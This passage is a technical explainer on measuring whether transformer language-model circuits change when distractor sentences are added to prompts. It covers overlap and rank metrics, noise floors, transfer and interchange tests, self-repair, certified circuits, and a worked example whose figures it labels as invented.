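### Following one component

The simplest score is the change in the effect of a component whose role the researcher already understands:

change = effect with distractor − effect with filler

For A, this is 1.2 − 3.0 = −1.8, a fall of 60%. If the researcher is right about A's role, the answer now depends less on looking up Mira's country. But this score covers only A. D rose from 0.4 to 1.5, which suggests the model has started to use the first-country rule.

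The result can also depend on the comparison prompt. *The Intrusion Pathway* measured how much a selected set of components supported different words. Support for words from the irrelevant text rose compared with both bare prompts and filler of the same token count, but support for the correct answer fell in only one of these comparisons.

### Overlap between circuits

A researcher can instead keep the most important components in each condition and compare the two sets. The Jaccard index is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

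J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

In the example, the top three components are A, B and C with filler, and B, C and D with the distractor. Two components are in both sets and four are in at least one, so J = 0.5. That is only slightly above the chance average of 0.37 for two random sets of three from six components. The result also depends on the cut-off. The top four components are the same in both conditions, so a researcher who kept four would report J = 1 and miss A's 60% fall.

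The choice of unit matters just as much. Li and Subramani compared circuits for six different tasks. With one tracing method, when the units were whole heads and MLP blocks, the circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models had an overlap of 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and for identifying an indirect object were identical. When the units were neurons, overlap was at most 0.19 in any model, apart from two tasks drawn from the same science exam. Measuring overlap between whole heads and MLP blocks is therefore unlikely to reveal the effect of adding one sentence about Jonas.

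Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* that comparing connections (edges) is a stricter test than comparing components. They traced the circuits that five open models use to grade text. Two of the larger models used mostly the same components for different grading tasks, but the specific edges overlapped less.

Feldhus and colleagues also show that two circuits can share a step even when the index is low. They asked Gemma-3-12B to judge whether sentences were grammatical, once with a 1–5 rating and once with a yes-or-no answer. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed, 3 were in both circuits, 9 only in the rating circuit and 5 only in the yes-or-no circuit, giving an index of 3/17, or about 0.18. Yet they conclude that the shared part makes the judgement and the other heads convert it into the requested format.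 *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), which studies prompts with factual distractors, likewise warns that low overlap between sets of heads is not in itself evidence of separate mechanisms.

The Jaccard index has three more blind spots:

- **Containment.** As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes, the index is symmetric and can't show that one circuit contains the other. A 100-edge circuit inside a 200-edge circuit scores 0.5, but so do two 150-edge circuits that share 100 edges. Reporting what share of each circuit is in the other separates these cases.
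- **Weight.** The index treats all edges as equally important. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, suggest that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core even when minor edges come and go.
- **Ties.** *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) found an overlap of 0.67 between the top ten heads of two versions of a model. The overlap fell sharply when the study broke ties between equally scored heads at random instead of in a fixed order.

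### Correlation between rankings

Rank correlation avoids the cut-off by comparing the order of all the components. If d is the difference between a component's two ranks and n is the number of components, Spearman's correlation without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. In the example, A drops from first to fourth while every other component moves by one place. The squared rank differences add up to 14, which gives ρ = 1 − 84/210 = 0.6.

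This score doesn't reflect the size of effects. If the distractor halved all six, ρ would still be 1. The score also gives the swap between E and F, which hardly matter, as much weight as a swap between the two strongest components. A real model has tens of thousands of edges, and the order of the weakest may be mostly noise. One remedy is to treat all ranks below some point as equal. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) does this below the top 10,000 when ranking tokens by the attention they receive. The same adjustment would work for components, although it brings back an arbitrary cut-off.

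### Sun's circuit stability

Sun built a general definition of stability on rank correlation. An ordinary circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out. Sun uses a "soft circuit", which gives each edge e a number:

c(e) = average of [loss without e − loss with the full model]

The average is over the problems in a task, and a larger value means removing the edge does more harm. Sun then divides the task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and computes a soft circuit for each. Two subtasks are α-equivalent if the Spearman correlation between their soft circuits is at least α. A model is ε-circuit stable if the average correlation between two randomly drawn subtasks exceeds ε. If there are several ways to divide the task, the lowest average among them must exceed ε.

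Gemma-2-2B has more than 79,000 edges by Sun's count, so removing them one by one would take too long. Sun instead estimated all the values at once from the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in each activation would affect the output. In the addition and Boolean studies, the substitute activations came from other problems in the same subtask.

**Addition.** Sun gave Gemma-2-2B problems of the form "a + b =", with one to eight digits in each number. This makes 64 subtasks. At α = 0.6 they fell into about five families:

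- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

The model therefore seems to treat a long number plus a short one differently from the same sum in reverse. Its accuracy also differed, by more than 20 percentage points on some mirrored pairs of subtasks, and was generally higher when the longer number came first. Sun concludes that the model hasn't fully learned that order doesn't matter in addition.

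The number of families depends heavily on the threshold α. At 0.4 all 64 subtasks formed one family, and 80% of the families emerged as α rose from 0.58 to 0.79. A separate plot of the soft circuits, which uses no threshold, showed similar groups, so the families are probably not just an artefact of choosing 0.6. It is less clear what separates them, because a model could read its two numbers through different edges and then add them in the same way, and Sun's score would still fall. Sun accepts this and argues that duplicate mechanisms are themselves a weakness, because simpler models should generalise better.

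Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers grew. Sun fitted curves to two groups of subtasks with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The high R² is less impressive than it sounds, because each curve had three adjustable parameters and only eight subtasks use two numbers of the same length.

Sun next tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Boolean expressions such as "not (True)". Sun measured stability first among expressions with parentheses, then among expressions without them, and then across both groups mixed together. If the model used the same circuits for both, mixing should not have lowered the score.

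When the only operator was "not", parentheses could not change the correct answer, but mixing still lowered stability significantly. Along with this change of circuit, adding parentheses reduced accuracy by 40% and often reversed the model's answer.

Parentheses can change the answer when an expression contains "and". For example, "not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. A competent model should respond to the difference, and phi-1.5 again used different circuits, but this time its accuracy changed little. The same was true with "or".

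A low stability score therefore coincided with a failure in one case but was the right result in the other. Sun could interpret the scores only by knowing how parentheses affect each kind of expression.

Sun also asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whether statements about sports were plausible. Both models had more stable circuits across subtasks when they wrote out their reasoning first. But the subtasks were five random groups of the same questions, and Sun acknowledges that this measures variation between samples more than differences between kinds of problem.

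Sun varied the problem in the first two studies and the prompting method in the third, but never added distractors. To adapt Sun's method, a researcher could treat prompts with filler and prompts with the distractor as two subtasks. It would be best to report the correlation between them directly, because Sun's definition of stability averages over pairs of randomly drawn subtasks. With two equally common subtasks, both draws pick the same subtask half the time and score 1, so a correlation of 0.6 between the two subtasks would become an average of 0.8.

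### Divergence from layer to layer

The other scores compare how much components matter. A researcher can also use the logit lens to compare what the model seems ready to answer at each layer. If P is the resulting probability distribution over tokens with filler and Q the one with the distractor, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all tokens. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. Suppose that at one layer the model gives Nairobi 80% and Lima 20% with filler, but 50% each with the distractor. The divergence is then about 0.07.

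This measure requires only one ordinary run per prompt and gives a curve over the layers, but it doesn't provide causal evidence and misses anything the logit lens can't detect. For example, two different routes would have a divergence of 0 if they favoured Nairobi equally at every layer.

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, used this score to study how small changes in wording affect three models. They took 677 problem pairs from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with an original and a variant in each pair. The variant renamed the characters in 341 pairs and reformatted the numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". These changes don't add a distractor, but they shouldn't affect the reasoning either. A "flip" is a pair in which the model solves the original and fails the variant.

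To summarise each curve, they introduced the Cascading Amplification Index. If Δₗ is the divergence at layer l, L is the last layer and l₀ is the first layer at which the model's top token differs between the two versions, then

index = (1 / (L − l₀)) × Σ 1[Δₗ₊₁ > Δₗ], summed from l = l₀ to L − 1

The term in square brackets is 1 when the divergence grows from one layer to the next and 0 otherwise, so the index is the share of steps at which the divergence grows. Divergences of 0.02, 0.05, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30 grow at three of four steps and give 0.75. The index does not depend on the size of each increase, so divergences of 0.020, 0.021, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 also give 0.75.

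| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, all pairs | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| Flips, names changed | 27.3% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Flips, numbers reformatted | 63.1% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Average index (flipped / stable pairs) | 0.616 / 0.545 | 0.548 / 0.511 | 0.500 / 0.472 |
| AUC of the index | 0.679 | 0.593 | 0.560 |
| AUC of the first differing layer | 0.579 | 0.540 | 0.605 |
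| Flips repaired by patching | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The index was higher on average in flipped pairs for all three models, but the averages were close. Even the best AUC, 0.679 for Mistral-7B, means that a random flipped pair has a higher index than a random stable pair about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off midway between their averages would catch 63% of the flips and wrongly flag 37% of the stable pairs. At Mistral's flip rate, 451 of 1,000 pairs would flip, and the test would catch 284 of them and wrongly flag 204 stable pairs. It would label 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 55% if every pair were labelled stable.

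Han and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴ for Mistral. This is strong evidence that the group averages differ, but it doesn't mean individual pairs are easy to tell apart. For Qwen, the first differing layer was a better predictor than the index.

Divergence at late layers also partly measures the answer itself, so the gap between flipped and stable pairs is more informative about the route at early layers. In Mistral, divergence was about 1.7 times as large in flipped pairs as in stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer.

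For 60 flips per model, Han and colleagues then copied activations from the original run into the variant run, one layer at a time, at the tokens that differed. They call Llama's failures "localized" because this patching usually restored the correct answer. They call Mistral's failures "distributed" and Qwen's "entangled". Attention mattered more in Mistral, and MLP blocks mattered more in Qwen. Each label is based on a single model, so the labels may reflect other differences between the models. Reformatting a number can also change the token count, which makes patching by position less reliable.

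Localised failures were still hard to repair. Adding the average difference between original and variant activations corrected 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's.

### The indirect-object circuit under changed prompts

The indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", is a good test of these scores because researchers know in detail the circuit the model uses for it. They usually describe the circuit in three steps: find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

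Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues came closest to a distractor test in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They added "Mary was happy" before John's second mention, and in a longer version also "Mary sat on a bench". Neither sentence changes the answer, but both repeat Mary's name, so the model should no longer be able to find the answer by discarding repeated names.

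| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit alone | Edges in the circuit found for this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 110 |
| One added sentence | 2.12 | 2.72 | 120 |
| Two added sentences | 1.23 | 3.17 | 130 |

GPT-2 still preferred "Mary" in about 89% of prompts with one added sentence. More surprisingly, the original circuit did better alone than as part of the full model. The improvement was a by-product of isolating the circuit. Researchers do this by replacing the activity on every path outside the circuit with an average, which blocked the path by which the repeated "Mary" would have reached the heads that detect duplicates. Only the second "John" could reach them, so the circuit always suppressed "John", the wrong answer. A transfer test based only on a high score would have counted this as success.

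When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits, they found the same 26 components and all 110 original edges, plus 10 new edges for each added sentence. The Jaccard index is therefore 1 for components, and for edges it is 0.92 with one added sentence and 0.85 with two. Despite these high scores, the logit difference fell by 39% and 65%, because the new edges carry a signal that works against the correct name. The researchers did not test filler of the same length, so part of the fall may come from the longer prompt.

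Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found a similar contrast between a whole head and the features it works alongside. Patching one name mover, head 9 in layer 9, gave a recovery of 1.02 on the original prompts, 1.07 with new places and objects, and 0.96 after a rewording to "it was John who handed a drink to", so by this measure the route hardly moved. Recovery can exceed 1 because other heads push the output the other way.

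Munigety also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, to find features that respond to particular names. After the rewording, these features were nearly as active as before, but removing one lowered the logit difference by only 0.42 on average, compared with 0.89 before. For the name Sid, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08. The model may have relied more on other features after the rewording. It had redundant ones, since it was still correct on 98% of the original type of prompt with fifteen name features removed.

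In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly. Their method identifies the signals that make each head attend where it does, so they could compare circuits by both their edges and the signals on them. They measured the difference between circuits with the Jaccard distance, 1 − J, and grouped similar circuits together.

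In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two groups according to which name came first, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups based on wording. The same head in layer 9 was active in both GPT-2 groups but received very different signals. The signals marked the correct name as the second item in a pair when it came second, but reflected more general cues about sentence structure when it came first. Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe the signals and regard those descriptions as suggestive.

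Other work also finds both shared and changing parts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, while *Query Circuits* (2025) reports a common sub-circuit across one indirect-object query and five paraphrases.

For the Mira question, moving Jonas from after Mira to before her could therefore change the circuit just by changing the order of the names. A researcher could check this by moving a sentence that names Jonas but contains nothing the model is likely to confuse with Mira's country, such as "Jonas slept well yesterday". It also makes sense to score components and the connections between them separately, since a score based on heads alone would have missed most of the changes in these studies.

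### When internal and output measures disagree

A larger internal change doesn't necessarily go with a larger change in output. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) damaged 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways: random characters, typing errors, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. They tested four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters).

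For the output, they measured divergence, which is the share of the generated text that changes, and negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Inside the models, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary locally.

Even the output measures could disagree with each other. In the smallest GPT-2 model, replacing 30% of tokens at random changed the generated text about as much as replacing 30% of words at random (0.577 and 0.569). But negative log-likelihood rose from 3.92 to 8.57 with random tokens and to 7.38 with random words. Random tokens also increased intrinsic dimension the most of the six kinds of damage.

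The GPT-2 models looked more robust than the Qwen models on one measure and less robust on another. With 30% random tokens, their negative log-likelihood rose by 0.86 less, but their intrinsic dimension changed more. Chan and colleagues caution that the two families split text into tokens differently, so their likelihoods are not strictly comparable. The paper gives no margin of error for the 0.86 difference. Intrinsic dimension describes the shape of the activations but does not measure whether the model uses the part that changed, so a large shift in it could leave the causal route intact.

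## Separating a real change of route from measurement noise

A measured circuit can change even when the model's computation doesn't, because the result of a circuit search depends on which questions the researcher used and on how the search ranks connections of nearly equal importance. If the circuits for the filler and distractor prompts have an overlap of 0.4, for example, two circuits extracted from filler prompts alone might overlap just as little. The noise floor is how much a measured route varies when a researcher measures it again under the same condition. The difference between the filler and distractor circuits is evidence of a changed route only if it exceeds this floor. Even then, the search may have picked different parts that perform the same function.

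### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou, Niu and colleagues demonstrate the problem in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target. The rule is the same for rare and common words, so changing how common the words are shouldn't require a new mechanism.

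The experiment used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and five sets of prompts. Four sets covered different bands of word frequency, and a control set mixed the bands. Finding a circuit for each model on three independent samples from each set gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. The algorithm used to find them, ACDC, goes through a model's connections one at a time, replaces each connection's value with the value from a corrupted run, and discards the connection if the output barely changes.

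The circuits passed the usual checks. In the four larger models, each one reproduced at least 80% of the model's accuracy by itself. Removing any of the 75 left accuracy below 0.5%. They also seemed to depend on word frequency:

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
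| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

The difference was statistically reliable in every model. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. A researcher could easily conclude that the model has a special mechanism for rare words.

The same-band column gives the noise floor, which makes that conclusion look much weaker. In Pythia-1.4B, the overlap between bands is 0.366, and two samples from the same band overlap by only 0.385, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence of two mechanisms. Circuits for rarer words were also slightly larger in the four larger models, which could explain why those circuits worked better on other words.

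### What the transfer tests found

A transfer test checks whether a circuit found in one condition also works in the other. Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared, then added the connections found in only one condition. They compared how much the added connections helped in that condition and elsewhere:

transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the original condition

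A transfer efficiency near 100% means that the connections help everywhere, and one near 0% means they help only where the search found them. Transfer efficiency was 81% in Pythia-70M and 93% to 97% in the larger models. In Pythia-1.4B, connections "specific" to one condition raised accuracy by 75.6 points in that condition and by 73.3 points elsewhere, while the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point.

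The connections specific to one condition were also unstable, with 87% to 93% of them appearing in only one of that condition's three samples. Most therefore seem to serve a general function, and the search happened to keep them in one circuit and drop them from another.

The connections found in all five conditions were too few on their own. They reproduced 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. When Makou and colleagues added the connections found in three or four conditions, the larger set closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The circuits therefore had enough in common to do the task, even though few of their connections appeared in all five conditions.

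The original condition kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Makou and colleagues attribute it to their method of replacing activations, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But zeros also left the three largest models near chance, where any advantage would be hard to detect. Replacing activations with averages gave no statistically significant advantage, but transfer efficiency in Pythia-1.4B fell to 66%. A slight real specialization is therefore still possible.

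In a further comparison, close to a distractor test, Makou and colleagues removed the ten random words between the two copies of the five-word sequence in prompts for Pythia-160M. The circuits for the long and short prompts had an overlap of 0.539, lower than the 0.557 between frequency bands. Yet each circuit kept at least 96% of its accuracy on the other prompt length. The long-prompt circuit scored 92.4% on long prompts and 88.9% on short ones, and the short-prompt circuit scored 82.7% on short prompts and 80.4% on long ones. Extra text can therefore change the measured circuit with little effect on its accuracy. Random words don't offer a plausible wrong answer, though, so this comparison is more relevant to filler than to a distractor like Jonas.

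### Interchange tests and a real difference in timing

Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. If the representations are interchangeable, the model should output the donor prompt's target. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands, and the average success rate between bands was within 0.4 points of the rate within one band. The swaps are weaker evidence than the transfer tests because they worked best in late layers (the last layer in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M), where the state probably already contains the answer.

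Word frequency did affect when the models settled on their answer. According to the logit lens, this happened later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61% to 72%). The difference would have looked like a change of route on a layer-by-layer score. The transfer tests suggest it was mostly a delay within the same mechanism, but Makou and colleagues could not explain its cause.

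### Testing connections rather than whole components

These results depend on what a researcher keeps when testing a circuit. Suppose the circuit includes one connection from an attention head to a later MLP block. A strict test keeps only that connection, while a looser and more common test keeps everything the head sends to later components, including signals the search rejected.

For the core shared by all five conditions, accuracy was 22 points higher under the looser test in Pythia-70M and 85 points higher in Pythia-1.4B, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. An incomplete circuit can therefore look almost perfect under the looser test. In a distractor experiment, both circuits could work on both kinds of prompt under that test even if the distractor had changed important connections, so transfer tests should keep only the selected connections.

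### A case with two real mechanisms

Makou and colleagues found no specialization by frequency, but a procedure that could never detect a change would have given the same result. They therefore built a positive control, a case in which they knew that the mechanism changed. They trained ten small transformers so that the first token determined whether the model had to copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

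Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the table, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse. This confirmed that the two rules used different parts before the circuit search began. The same search and transfer tests then gave very different results from those for word frequency:

| | Word frequency (Pythia) | Two rules (small transformers) |
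|---|---|---|
| Overlap within a condition | 0.385 to 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Overlap across conditions | 0.366 to 0.763 | 0.211 |
| Transfer efficiency | 81% to 97% | −6% |

The negative figure means that connections specific to one rule slightly harmed performance on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a complete switch between two mechanisms in a four-layer model. A distractor that only shifts the balance between two paths in a large model would be harder to detect.

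The main result held in two further checks. With EAP-IG, a method that estimates the importance of every connection from the model's gradients, the advantage for the original condition was at most 4.6 points. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. ACDC has a limitation that matters particularly for distractor tests: it keeps or drops a connection at all token positions together, so it could miss the effect of a distractor that moves a step of the computation from one position to another.

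### How the unit and the method affect stability

In the copying study, the noise came from repeated sampling. Li and Subramani show that the choice of unit can matter even more. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, and used five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each circuit contained the 10% of units with the highest importance scores. If Cᵢ is the circuit for example i, and S is the set of units found in at least half of the circuits for that task, then

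Reuse = average over i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If 18 of the 20 units in an example's circuit are in S, reuse for that example is 90%. With EAP-IG, median reuse was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons. A second method, RelP, gave 78.4% and 4.5%.

A circuit could have high reuse without capturing how the model did a particular task. Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit and compared the fall in accuracy with the average fall from removing the other tasks' circuits. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more when the circuits were made of components, compared with 29.4 points more when they were made of neurons. The component circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

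Component circuits may be too coarse to show the effect of a distractor. Neuron circuits would differ between questions even without one, so it helps to average importance scores over many questions before selecting neurons. The noise floor has to come from the same kind of circuit as the one being tested.

The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. For whole components, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. This is partly because EAP-IG consistently favoured MLP blocks, which made up over 93% of its circuits in the Gemma-2 models. A researcher who used one method for filler prompts and another for distractor prompts would mostly measure the difference between the methods.

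Changing the settings of a single method can also change the circuit it finds. When Méloux and colleagues changed how EAP-IG combined scores across examples and how it replaced activations, the overlap with their reference circuit for a Llama model fell to 0.086 on a number-comparison task.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that a stability claim should always name the method behind it. They mapped the image regions that mattered to three chest X-ray classifiers, and compared the maps from before and after further training. InceptionV3's maps were more stable than DenseNet201's with one mapping method (0.777 against 0.699), but less stable with another (0.643 against 0.690). Image maps are very different from circuits, so this is only an analogy for language models. Li and Subramani's results are more direct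 evidence that the same caution applies to circuits.

### Backup components

Ablation can mislead because later parts of the model respond to the missing component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed the output of one layer at a time from a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, the contribution of attention layer 20 grew when they ablated attention layer 18. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

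If a layer adds 10 points to Nairobi's score, removing it might lower the score by only 3, because later layers can make up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that this repair is imperfect and noisy, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying every result by a fixed factor.

It may also be wrong to picture spare parts that switch on after damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already opposing the ablated signal. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Instead of just deleting the signal from one or two key neurons, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later unit r to the judgement was close to a straight line:

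Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

A unit that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then rise as the key signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found a reliable slope in 68, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope gives the correct judgement more support as the key signal weakens, so deleting the signal can appear to activate a backup. The researchers chose units linked to words for true and false, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

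A component's ablation effect combines its direct effect on the answer with the response of later layers to its removal. A distractor could change the ablation effect by altering only that response. To check for this, a researcher can also measure the direct effect alone, which is what the component adds to the answer's score when everything else stays fixed. If the direct effect is the same with filler and with the distractor but the ablation effect differs, the change is probably in later layers.

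### Many circuits can fit equally well

More fundamentally, there may be no single correct circuit to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers, and each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways.

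Larger networks had more valid explanations, but training on several tasks at once reduced the number. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently. Also, the full network may not rely on a circuit even if that circuit can reproduce the answer by itself.

The Pythia results suggest that a similar problem affects real language models. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC can remove the one it measures as slightly less useful, which makes the other essential. A small difference in the prompts can change which connection is removed, so the two resulting circuits will look different even though the model had both connections all along.

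Different circuits are not always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied several defensible choices in the analysis, including the search objective, the type of ablation and the prompt wording. Agreement between the resulting circuits' functions was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.0146 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This result comes from one model and one task, and it is compatible with Makou and colleagues' result because they varied the analysis much less. It is still a good reason to run a transfer test each time.

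Transfer tests depend on a measure of how well a circuit reproduces the full model, which is also fragile. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices involved in every ablation, including whether to remove components or connections, what to replace them with, and at which token positions. No two of the published methods they compared made all six choices the same way. A researcher should therefore fix all six before looking at the distractor results.

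### Certified circuits

One remedy is to keep only the parts of a circuit that appear consistently under repeated sampling. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) randomly deletes some of the example prompts, runs the circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each run either includes or excludes each connection. If the probability of inclusion is reliably above a threshold τ, the method includes the connection. If the probability of exclusion is above τ, it excludes the connection. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the connection out of the final circuit.

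The votes come with a mathematical guarantee. If each prompt has probability p of deletion, then with 99.9% confidence no decision to include or exclude a connection would change after up to r edits to the set of prompts, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

An edit adds, removes or replaces one prompt. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1. Larger sets of prompts allow more deletion and larger values of r, up to 59 in these experiments. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and matched their 100% accuracy. Because the method reuses computations, 1,000 runs took about 2.4 times as long as one.

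The guarantee doesn't cover a distractor test, because adding Jonas to 200 prompts counts as 200 edits. It also doesn't show that the circuit is the only one that works, since a method can make the same arbitrary choice every time. Certification is most useful within each condition, where it removes unstable connections before the researcher compares the filler and distractor conditions.

Other methods address different sources of noise. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the search with different analysis settings and sorts connections into core, contingent and noise by how often they recur. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces CEAP, a scoring method that produced circuits at least as stable as EAP-IG's when the prompts changed.

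### A procedure, worked once

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether adding "Jonas once visited Peru" changes the model's route to the answer "Nairobi" more than adding "It rained again yesterday" does. The model is about equally accurate with either sentence.

The researcher first measures the noise floor by drawing six separate samples of 200 questions and running ACDC on the filler and distractor versions of each, with the same settings throughout. Two filler circuits overlap by 0.46 on average and two distractor circuits by 0.44, so the baseline for circuits from the same condition is about 0.45.

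**2. Comparing the distractor effect with the noise floor.** Filler and distractor circuits have an average overlap of 0.36. This average uses only pairs from different samples, to match the noise floor. To test whether chance could explain the gap of 0.09, the researcher swaps the filler and distractor labels within samples in every possible way. Six samples allow 32 distinct groupings, and the true grouping has the largest gap, so p = 1/32, or about 0.03. Five samples would have allowed only 16 groupings, so p could not have fallen below 0.06.

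**3. Transfer tests in both directions.** The researcher keeps only the selected connections and tests each circuit on new questions. The shared core contains the connections in both circuits.

| Circuit | Accuracy with filler | Accuracy with distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core | 50% | 48% |
| Filler circuit | 90% | 61% |
| Distractor circuit | 86% | 88% |

Connections found only with filler add 40 points with filler but 13 with the distractor, a transfer efficiency of 0.33. Connections found only with the distractor add 40 points with the distractor and 36 with filler, a transfer efficiency of 0.90. The circuits are about the same size, so size doesn't explain the asymmetry. The distractor circuit seems to contain a more general method.

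**4. The researcher runs interchange tests.** Replacing Kenya with Japan changes the answer to Tokyo in 86% of filler prompts and 84% of distractor prompts, so the model uses the country in both. The researcher then replaces the representation of "Mira" in the question with that of an unknown name. Nairobi's lead over Tokyo falls by 12% with filler (8% to 15% across the six samples) and by 82% with the distractor (76% to 87%). The model mostly names the capital of the only country available when the prompt contains filler, but it looks up where Mira lives when the prompt includes Jonas.

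**5. Testing a known change.** The researcher replaces the filler with "Kenya's new capital is Zorvia". To answer "Zorvia", the model has to use the prompt instead of its stored fact about Nairobi. Overlap with the filler circuits falls to 0.22, and neither circuit scores above 20% on the other's prompts, so the tests can detect a change of this size. The researcher also tries a second filler sentence, which should leave the route unchanged. Its circuits have an overlap of 0.45 with the original filler circuits and transfer almost perfectly.

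**6. Repeating the test with a second method.** EAP-IG's circuits have an overlap of only 0.30 with ACDC's, but this matters less than whether both methods support the same conclusion. EAP-IG's circuits overlap less across conditions (0.50 on average) than within them (0.60), and its filler circuit again does poorly with the distractor (58%).

The evidence therefore points to a real change of route, and in this case a good one. Other combinations of results would have a different meaning:

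| Overlap across conditions | Transfer | Interchange tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the noise floor | Works both ways | Same result | No detectable change |
| Below the noise floor | Works both ways | Same result | Different circuits that do the same work |
| At the noise floor | Works both ways | Different results | The same connections carry different information |
| Below the noise floor | Fails at least one way | Different results | A changed route |

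Successful transfer can be misleading. In the GPT-2 experiment with repeated names, for example, the isolated circuit did better than the full model. This is one reason to run the interchange tests on the full model.

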